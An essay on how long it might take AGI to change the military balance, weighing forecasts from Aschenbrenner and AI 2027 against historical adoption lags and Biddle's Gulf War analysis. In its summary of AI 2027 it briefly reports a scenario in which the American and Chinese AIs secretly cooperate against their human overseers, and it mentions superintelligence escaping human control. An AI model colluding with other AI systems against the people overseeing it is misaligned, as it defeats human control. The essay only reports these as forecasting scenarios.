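# From AGI forecasts to dates for a shift in military power

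## Why an AGI date is not a military date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish estimates of when it will first exist, and some governments consider what those estimates mean militarily. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals.

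If that expectation held without qualification, AGI and a shift in military power would arrive at almost the same time. But the two dates can be far apart, because armed forces need much more than a model before they can fight with it, and because rivals adapt.

### What an AGI forecast predicts

Forecasters do not share one definition of AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects commissioned papers that each use their own definition. Most of these definitions at least require a system to do a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

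Transformative AI and superintelligence are often discussed alongside AGI. Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than its design or level of skill, and means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and its speed is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fast takeoff, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still, until progress becomes an "intelligence explosion". The paper also allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt.

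How people define AGI affects what they think governments should do. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants work through an AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

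Even forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may be predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, separates three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage, while economists mostly forecast the third. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

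A shift in the military balance would be an effect of AGI. Most AGI forecasts are about when the capability will exist. They usually leave out which country will have the system and how far behind the next country will be, both of which a defence planner would want to know. Sarma and colleagues put comparing national capabilities outside the scope of their study.

### The military lag

A simple sum keeps the two dates apart:

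M = A + L

A is the milestone date, when the AI capability named in the forecast first exists. L is the military lag, the time from that date to the military advantage. M is the military date, when that advantage begins.

Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory finishes a model that can direct several hundred drones through heavy jamming better than any human crew. A is then 2030, but no brigade can fight with the model yet. The drones in service have processors too weak to run it, factories make too few new drones, commanders have no rules for when software may choose a target, and nobody has trained with it. If the army needs six years to fix these problems, L is six years and M is 2036. The army has fielded the capability only when trained units hold it in numbers that matter, so a demonstration in 2031 or a signed contract in 2032 would not count.

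The example is invented, but current experience with military AI is similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that AI plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, and judged that wider adoption could be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems such as drones. This suggests that L varies by application. Software that helps an analyst sort reports can run on computers the headquarters already owns, but a drone force has to be manufactured.

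People who have worked inside defence ministries tend to stress the organisation more than the hardware. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared the problem to sitting down to a feast with a wired jaw. Such interviews are evidence of where experienced people expect the delay to arise, but they do not measure the delay.

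The electrification of American factories offers a rough historical comparison. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electric power. They also warn against applying that lag to AI, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is probably a better guide to how quickly analysts could adopt AI than to how quickly a drone brigade could, since ChatGPT's users needed nothing they did not already have.

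A long lag also does more harm when technology moves quickly. Pruet and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on their being hard to find. On these assumptions, before the last boat had made its first deployment, the science would be fifty years past what planners expected for the end of the class's life. This thought experiment is about the science, and someone would still have to build the sensors in shipyards and factories. But it shows why a planner cannot treat L as a delay that leaves the expected benefit unchanged.

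### Advantage is relative

So far the sum has described one country. Military advantage needs two. As Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put it, "advantage is necessarily relative": if AI improves military capability only gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity. What matters is therefore the window of advantage, the time between the leader fielding a capability and the rival matching or countering it:

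window = (the rival's match date or counter date, whichever is earlier) − (the leader's fielding date)

Take two invented states, X and Y. In each case below X has the better model and has it two years sooner.

| Case | X has the model | X fields it | Y has its model | Y fields it | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X adopts faster | 2030 | 2036 | 2032 | 2040 | Four years, for X |
| Both field together | 2030 | 2038 | 2032 | 2038 | None |
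| Y adopts faster | 2030 | 2040 | 2032 | 2037 | Three years, for Y |

If both states field the capability in 2038, each has much stronger forces than before, but neither has gained on the other. There is then no military date, however accurate the AGI forecast was. If Y adopts faster, it holds the advantage for three years despite its inferior model, assuming that model is good enough for the job. A state can also lose its advantage to a countermeasure before its rival matches the capability. If X fields its drones in 2036 and Y fields a jammer that defeats them in 2037, X's advantage lasts one year instead of four.

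Leaving counters aside, X's window is its lead in models plus Y's fielding lag minus its own. In the case where Y adopts faster, X leads by two years in models but takes ten years to field them against Y's five, so its window is minus three years, meaning that Y fields first. If the lead in models is only months and the lags are years, a modest difference in how well the two armies adopt will outweigh the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a historical parallel. Britain introduced tanks in the First World War, but Germany surpassed it in the Second by adopting them systematically. The parallel is loose because two decades separated the wars, and it supports the direction of the argument more than any particular length of time.

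The forum post *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* considers an extreme case in which technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history. A three-year delay in procurement would then leave an army with equipment roughly a century out of date, and a rival or even a private group might beat it with a hundredth of its budget. This conclusion assumes that somebody could turn new ideas into working weapons at the faster pace while the army could not, and much of the dispute is about whether anybody could.

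*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) formally analyzes how long a lead in AI models would last. In its analysis, a follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month as knowledge spreads from the leader. The paper defines catch-up time as the number of months for which the leader could halt and still be ahead. At an invented rate of a tenth of the gap each month, diffusion alone would close half of the gap in about seven months if the leader stood still. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that because AI ideas cross borders so easily, military advantage goes to whoever can build on them and "field them fastest". Espionage could shorten the lead further. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that if AI improves continuously, there may be no single step at which one side's model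 gives it a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind.

Some writers expect the reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the belief that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The follower's date would then move later as the leader advanced, and the leader's army might have time to use what its laboratories had developed even if it was slow to adopt it. This remains a conjecture about takeoff, because nobody has yet observed a race under those conditions.

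Beliefs about AI could affect war and peace before the military date. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology as well as on what it can do. A government that thought its rival was close to being able to launch a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, possibly before either A or M.

### A sudden weapon or a slow shift

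How long L is depends heavily on the way in which AGI is supposed to change the balance. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out "five hard national security problems" in a paper of February 2025, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarised them for a US Senate subcommittee. Two of the five bear directly on the military balance. (The others are non-experts who gain the means to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability during the race itself.)

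AGI could shift military power through a "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and rewards whoever has it first. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyberdefences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. AGI could also cause a systemic shift, in which many militaries gain access to it and adopt it at scale, changing the basic contests of warfare, such as hiding against finding or precision against mass. Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, says that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough.

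Mitre gives no durations for either, and according to RAND the original paper contains no guess about whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. Still, the two fairly clearly imply different values of L. If the wonder weapon is a cyber weapon, the lag should be short, because software needs no new factory. A systemic shift requires equipment, training and reorganisation across whole armed forces, which implies a long lag.

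The term "wonder weapon" can mislead, because such a weapon may depend on equipment that has yet to be built. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists other proposed wonder weapons, including an AGI that fully reveals the battlefield or the location of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. That could come quickly if existing sensors already collect enough data. If it requires thousands of new satellites and undersea sensors, those would have to be produced first. The essay also notes that powerful states often struggle to turn military capability into the political results they want, and a sudden weapon would not remove that difficulty.

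### Three views of the gap

Some writers expect a lead in AI to become military dominance within months or a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Others expect armed forces to take decades to absorb AI. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, uses the history of electricity to argue that the largest military effects will come only after a long gestation period. A third group expects about a decade of AI-driven economic growth to give the leader the means to outbuild its rival. Similarly, according to Pruet and colleagues, long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did.

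Part of the disagreement is about terms. Those who expect rapid dominance usually count from the arrival of superintelligence or automated AI research, whereas the adoption argument applies to AI as a broad technology that is already spreading. Writers also differ in what they mean by an advantage. A state that can defeat its rival's conventional forces may still face that rival's nuclear weapons, and James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would change this.

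The rest of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet. The views differ on how fast takeoff would be, which steps between a working model and a trained force would cause delays, and whether advanced AI could speed up testing, production and training as well as research. They also rest on different assumptions, often unstated, about whether a country would have enough computing power to run its best models across its economy and military at once.

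## The view that military dominance follows within months or a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a short military lag in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He argues that a country with superintelligence would dominate every country without it, and that a lead of one to three years would be enough, or perhaps a few months if takeoff is fast. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine" and also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Aschenbrenner explains in more detail how such a lead would become military power.

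### From automated researchers to a century of weapons

The argument begins with AI research because people do that work entirely on computers. An AI that could read papers, plan experiments, write code and interpret results could do the job without a robot body. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay in the series, Aschenbrenner estimates how many of these AI researchers could run at once. By 2027 he expects fleets of chips equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Based on 2024 prices, they would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour, roughly the output of 200 million people if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. Keeping half the chips free for experiments would leave about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

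He claims that research would go ten times faster, not a million times, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Ten times that pace would give five orders of magnitude in a year, which is a decade of progress at the old rate. By his estimate, AI would go from human level to superintelligence in about a year. He allows a couple more years if the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate.

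Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the objection he finds most compelling. Universities already employ tens of thousands of AI researchers, yet they contribute little to the best models, apparently because they lack computing power. If so, millions of automated researchers might also spend their time waiting for chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other problems and did not know the laboratories' methods, and that automated researchers would choose their experiments far better. This answer is reasonable, but the figure of ten is still his own judgement.

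Aschenbrenner then expects superintelligence, applied to weapons, to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. In his illustration, a twentieth-century army moving at that speed would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. He also thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, a possibility that *Superintelligence Strategy* raises too.

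This pace makes even a short lead important. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to about 20 to 30 years of technology at the old rate. Aschenbrenner estimates that the United States and its allies had about that much of an advantage over Iraq in 1991. A one-year lead, the lower end of his range, would reach 20 years only if the century of progress took five years.

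### Weapons to build, or an attack at once

Aschenbrenner describes two ways in which superintelligence could produce dominance, and they imply very different lags.

In one, AI designs new weapons and the leader builds them in large numbers. He mentions robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concedes that robots might delay this by a few years while engineers solve the remaining software problems, test machines in the physical world and make enough robots to start building factories. He also expects rivals to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before it gains "a sufficient physical advantage", such as a missile defence or a drone swarm. So even on his account, the leader would have superintelligence for a time before it had dominance. He expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

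In the other, the leader uses its first superintelligences almost immediately, before it has deployed them widely. He bases his claim about a lead of months on this, but words it cautiously, saying that it is "plausible" and that "perhaps" they would be enough. His examples in *Situational Awareness* are hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and engineered pathogens. Only the hacking relies purely on software. Someone would still have to make the drones and pathogens, though in much smaller quantities than an army needs.

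A cyberattack of this kind resembles the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the Senate, and its lag could be weeks. The leader would not need a new army, because it could exploit the confusion with its existing forces. But the AI would have to reach the rival's critical systems, including any kept off outside networks, and disable enough of them at the same time. The advantage would last until the rival restored its systems, unless the leader did something permanent in the meantime. Aschenbrenner does not estimate how long such an outage would last.

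The choice between these two mechanisms can change the military date more than a disagreement about when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029. If hacking is enough, M could also be 2029. If the leader needs three or four years to build new weapons, M is 2032 or 2033. Someone who accepts the argument about automated research still has to decide which mechanism to expect.

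### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much military advantage a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and by his account the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights. An Iraqi engineer could have understood all of these technologies, which supports his point that a decisive advantage does not need godlike technology.

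The numbers may need some correction. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle counts 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops and finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. This weakens the claim of parity only slightly, because in several of the hardest battles the Iraqis had equal or greater numbers and still lost almost everything.

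The timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. The coalition had turned research into fighting power before the war began in 1991. It had already bought its tanks and aircraft and trained their crews. The war is good evidence of what a fielded lead can do to an opponent, but not of how quickly a country can field one. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Hernán Cortés, who overthrew the Aztec empire after landing with about 500 Spaniards, has the same problem, because the Spaniards arrived with weapons they already knew how to use.

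The size of an advantage and its date are separate questions. Suppose two countries each need ten years to turn new research into equipped and trained units, and one is two years ahead in research. When the leader's new forces appear, they will be two years of research ahead of the rival's, which at Aschenbrenner's pace equals about 20 years of technological progress at the old rate. The Gulf War comparison could then be right about how lopsided a war would be, even though such a war could not happen for a decade. The delay would also give the rival ten years to steal designs, prepare countermeasures or attack first.

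Aschenbrenner's nuclear history is better evidence about speed. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, and the hydrogen bomb followed seven years later. Human scientists did this work, and the intervals are short for weapons that changed the balance of power. But part of that time went into building an industry to make the materials, and faster thinking would not shorten construction as easily as it would shorten physics research.

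### Skill and error

Biddle also argues that advanced technology kept coalition losses so low only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes and coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit them. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop modern tank rounds, and on a flat desert they showed attackers where the tanks were from thousands of metres away. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force of the coming attack.

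Technology alone does not explain the pattern of losses. Two divisions of US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks that lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled force simulating the Soviet-built T-72, which Iraq also used, had almost always beaten American units in M1A1s.

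Biddle tested his explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment attacked a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, had reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation and could rerun it under different conditions. In the runs below, the American force has 68 armoured vehicles, and any condition not mentioned is the same as in the battle, including both Iraqi errors.

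| Change to the battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but dig in badly | About 2 |
| US has no thermal sights | 16 |
| US has no thermal sights, and Iraqis receive warning | 39 |
| US has neither thermal sights nor air supremacy | 40 |
| US attacks in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

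The simulated American force, with all its technology, lost more than 70 percent of its vehicles to a defender that made neither mistake, and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi vehicles instead of 86. Its thermal sights were much less useful because they could not detect tanks hidden below ground level. The last row matters for the military lag because it means a state could have all the better equipment and still suffer heavy losses if its troops had not learned to use it well. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less when both sides are skilled. If he is right, Iraq is a poor guide to how a more capable rival would fare against the same technological lead.

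Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that Biddle set out to explain why the coalition lost so few people, and a state can win decisively without record-low losses. Daryl Press, another political scientist, argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough for a rout. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answers that Press had chosen an easier question. He adds that Press's example of technology beating skilled defenders was a battle against unskilled ones, who still destroyed four M1A1s. For a claim about dominance, however, the easier question is arguably the right one. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001), Press argued that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary for the victory, and he gave weight to the ground troops' superior training and equipment. His account makes technology an important part of the explanation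 but does not isolate its effect.

A better reply uses Biddle's own results. In his simulation, correcting one of the two errors hardly helped the Iraqis, and they did well against the full American technology only when they corrected both. Biddle explained in a later commentary that the simulation also gave them American standards of skill in everything else. A defender has to be closer to perfect against a more advanced attacker. If superintelligence opened a much wider gap than the one in 1991, perhaps no army could be good enough. New sensors might also find the tanks that thermal sights missed.

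AI could supply the skill as well. Aschenbrenner points out that a company would have to train only one automated worker and could then copy it. An army might be able to copy drone-flying software in the same way, and so gain a million expert pilots without years of exercises. For forces made up mostly of machines, this would answer a large part of Biddle's objection. But a rival with slightly older AI could also use it to site its defences, pass on warnings and avoid the kind of errors that ruined the Republican Guard. The argument is therefore weaker against a rival that is only a few months behind than against one with no comparable AI.

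### The lag in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, dates a similar sequence of events. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the same co-author, notes that this first phase avoids most physical obstacles, such as the time needed to build factories, and leaves a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

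In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues, and the leading American company has an AI far beyond any human researcher in November 2027, with its Chinese competitor three months behind. By mid-2028 the American AI surpasses the best people in every field and promises the US military new weapons within a few months. In 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones, new missile interceptors and missiles that are harder to intercept. This implies a lag of about one to two years between superintelligence and transformed armed forces.

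This is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of the lag, but it does not produce his result. Both countries rearm at about the same time, so the three-month American lead gives no clear period of advantage. The scenario is not a clean test of his claim, because the two countries' AIs are secretly cooperating against the humans and have no motive to fight each other.

In the other ending, the American company slows down to make its AI safer, loses its lead and then regains a small one. Its AI estimates in February 2028 that aggressive use in the economy and the military could advance civilisation "by decades in a year or two". The AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but production is limited by how quickly people can buy equipment and assemble machines. The forecasters suppose that converted car factories and other plants could reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. They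 acknowledge that this would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines, but argue that it is plausible because superintelligences would direct every stage.

Cyberattacks are less decisive in this ending than Aschenbrenner suggests they could be. American attacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese project by about 25 percent when the two countries' AIs are about equal, and by 40 percent when the Americans pull slightly ahead. AI 2027 therefore assumes that hacking would slow a rival with comparable AI but not stop it. The percentages are assumptions, and the forecasters say that from October 2027 on they are guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than people.

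Even if automated AI research arrives later than in the scenario, the lag between superintelligence and military dominance could stay the same, because it depends mostly on assumptions about factories.

### What the view requires

The case for dominance within months or a few years depends on several claims, any of which could fail without the others:

- **Fast progress after human-level AI.** AI research must speed up roughly tenfold despite limited computing power. If superintelligence takes ten years to follow AGI, a short lag after superintelligence does not put the military date close to the AGI date.
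- **Enough computing power for everything at once.** The leader must be able to run its AI researchers, its weapons designers and eventually its machines in the field. Aschenbrenner's count of 100 million researchers already uses half of a very large fleet.
- **Fast building and testing.** New weapons must get through trials and into production almost as quickly as AI can design them, and units must learn to use them. An attack by hacking alone could avoid most of this.
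- **A lead that lasts.** Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. He also thought a responsible leader might have to pause for six months to make its AI safe, which would use up a lead of two months three times over.
- **A rival that cannot defend itself.** Its networks must be open to attack, or its forces must be unable to cope with the new weapons. Its nuclear deterrent must fail as well if the leader is to impose its will on a great power at acceptable cost.
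- **Control over the AI.** Amadori and colleagues identify this as the assumption that separates those who expect dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape human control. In the first ending of AI 2027 the weapons arrive on time, but neither government is really in charge of them.

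## The view that armed forces will absorb advanced AI over decades

Writers who expect a slow change doubt that armed forces could absorb new weapons almost as fast as AI designs them. They point to how long earlier technologies took to be adopted.

### Electricity as the precedent

*Engines of Power* bases its argument on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses across industries, and brings its full benefits only once other things change to suit it. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines around the flow of work.

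Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the changes that follow when a general-purpose technology spreads through armed forces. These changes come from a wide range of applications rather than one weapon. The technology also makes civilian industry more productive, so a country can produce more for war. The largest effects come only after a long delay.

Electricity fits this description well. Late in the nineteenth century, armies and navies used it for searchlights, telegraphs and firing ships' guns. A central director could fire all of a ship's guns at once with a single trigger, which helped the new dreadnought battleships shoot accurately at long range. Radio, jamming and radar followed. By 1960, electrical installations made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

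None of these was the war-winning electrical weapon that people had expected. Magazines had predicted rays that would destroy everything in their path. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe conclude that people should be deeply sceptical of early attempts to predict AI's strategic effects. That scepticism would also apply to confident predictions that AI will produce no decisive weapon.

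They trace the adoption of two electrical technologies, each in one service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late. The last two columns below follow from the dates they give.

| Application | Enabling invention | First introduced | In wide use | Years from invention | Years from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1888 | 1900 | 1914 | 26 | 14 |
| Radio in air forces | 1888 | 1916–18 | 1938 | 50 | About 20 |
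| Electric firing in the British navy | 1886 | Early 1870s | 1914 | 28 | About 40 |
| Electric-powered guns in the US Army | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s | Over 70 | About 10 |

These dates support a lag of decades, but not one of any particular length. "In wide use" is a loose standard, since the British navy's radio network was still patchy in 1914 and only about half of its battle fleet had central firing. The army may have adopted electric-powered guns late because it had no earlier need for them, not because it tried and failed. The British navy also began firing guns electrically more than a decade before the invention used as the comparison's starting point.

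For AGI, the lag is probably better counted from a technology's introduction than from the discovery behind it, because AGI would be a working system from the start. Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888, by contrast, did not give anyone a working radio. Counted from introduction, the lags run from about 10 to 40 years.

Equipment was often available long before organisations were ready to use it. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899, but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skilled people were scarce too. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States did not form one until 1898, during its war with Spain. Britain founded a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942 to maintain and repair equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 officers and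 men.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, so the delay they describe begins well before AGI. They suggest that it could last until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. If AGI arrives in 2035, a transformation in the 2050s implies an L of 15 to 24 years. A later AGI date would make L shorter.

But they observe that a new general-purpose technology can start a fresh transformation, as the transistor did in the 1940s. If AGI differs enough from earlier AI to count as a new general-purpose technology, 40 years from 2035 would put the transformation in 2075. They acknowledge some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did, which would make both dates earlier.

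### Which armed forces would gain

Ding and Dafoe argue that a slow transformation favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, because most of the relevant engineers, companies and equipment are outside the military. For AI, they think a wide base of ordinary engineers matters more than a few star researchers.

They test this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to adopt electricity. It sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had too few skilled electrical workers and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. In 1914 its communications were so poor that the Germans could learn its detailed marching orders. One of the two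 main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Russians lost the battle, and the Germans took 100,000 prisoners.

Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' submarines, which needed a much narrower group of specialists, to test whether Russia was bad at adopting any new technology. Russia did far better with submarines. Before the war it had 18 diesel-electric ones, some as good as the best foreign models. The test is sensible but imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines and the war cut off the supply.

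The submarine is also a reason to doubt that every AI application will take decades. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. If AI changes the military balance through one of Mitre's wonder weapons, the submarine's lag of about 13 years may be a better precedent than electricity's.

### Money and organisation

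Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose work Mitre cited to the Senate, offers another explanation of why armed forces adopt technology at different speeds. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), has two variables. Financial intensity is how much money an innovation requires, and organisational capital is an armed force's capacity to change how it works.

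A headquarters might buy software to summarise intelligence reports. The software costs little by military standards, and the analysts can keep their jobs and their chain of command. Both barriers are low, so the theory implies that the leader and its rivals would adopt the software quickly. L would be short, but so would the window of advantage. In a 2018 article that *Engines of Power* quotes, Horowitz described a similar possibility, in which commercially driven AI spreads rapidly and narrows the gap between armed forces. He added that this might not happen if the most important military uses came only from military research, or if computing cost so much that only the wealthiest countries could afford the best systems.

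An army that wants to replace tank brigades with drone swarms has a harder task, because it must disband units, retrain officers and decide who may authorise an attack. A larger budget is not enough to make these changes, so the theory implies slow and uneven adoption. The force that reorganised best might also keep its advantage for longer, because a rival could not catch up just by buying software.

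The defence analyst Paul Scharre likewise sees organisation as the main constraint. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarised, he estimated that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" between organisational cultures. He expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare.

The Cipher Brief (2026) applies this reasoning to the gap between American and Chinese models. It cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three to seven months, and calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations, because they lack clean data, clear authority to act,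 and connections to older equipment. Estes's account is a judgement from experience, and measured acquisition times would be firmer evidence of the delay.

### Limits on what intelligence can win

In a November 2025 essay for Perry World House, Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people suppose. The essay is mainly about the size of the advantage. Even if an armed force fielded AGI quickly, it might not become dominant.

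His argument begins with unpredictability. Suppose an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will meet the blocking force half the time, however intelligent its planners are. Game theorists call such deliberate randomness a mixed strategy. Weisiger's historical example is the German invasion of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

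The coin toss protects the defender only from being outguessed. An attacker with better sensors might see which road is blocked, and one with much better weapons might win on either road. The argument therefore works better against the idea of a brilliant machine strategist than against Aschenbrenner's idea of an army decades ahead in technology.

Weisiger points out that modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place. Defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. AGI could find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. He expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack.

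Weisiger thinks AGI has its best chance of greatly outperforming people in cyberwarfare, the mechanism that also gives Aschenbrenner his shortest lag. But governments have already protected critical systems against human hackers, and some of those systems have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to cross one. He adds that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. This is good evidence about human attackers but weaker evidence about a far more capable attacker. Air gaps are also imperfect, because people still have to carry data and equipment across them.

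Weisiger also expects rivals to respond to whatever works. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming and simple netting. Heavy firepower would keep destroying the machines that an AGI directs, so the supply of replacements would limit what the AGI could do. If a force lost 10,000 drones a day and its factories made 3,000, it could soon use only 3,000 a day, however well the AGI flew them.

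He also notes that armed forces can get many of the benefits of faster decisions from AI well below the level of AGI. A country with AGI would have a large advantage over an army with no modern AI, but a smaller one over an advanced rival that already uses simpler systems. Like Fearon, he expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks on a nuclear state's core interests.

Weisiger does not measure any of these effects, and he accepts that the benefits of advanced AI could be significant in the longer term. His argument is most persuasive for the first years after AGI, when both sides would still fight with forces much like today's. It is weaker if AI-designed weapons later change what a prepared defence can withstand.

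### From invention to everyday use

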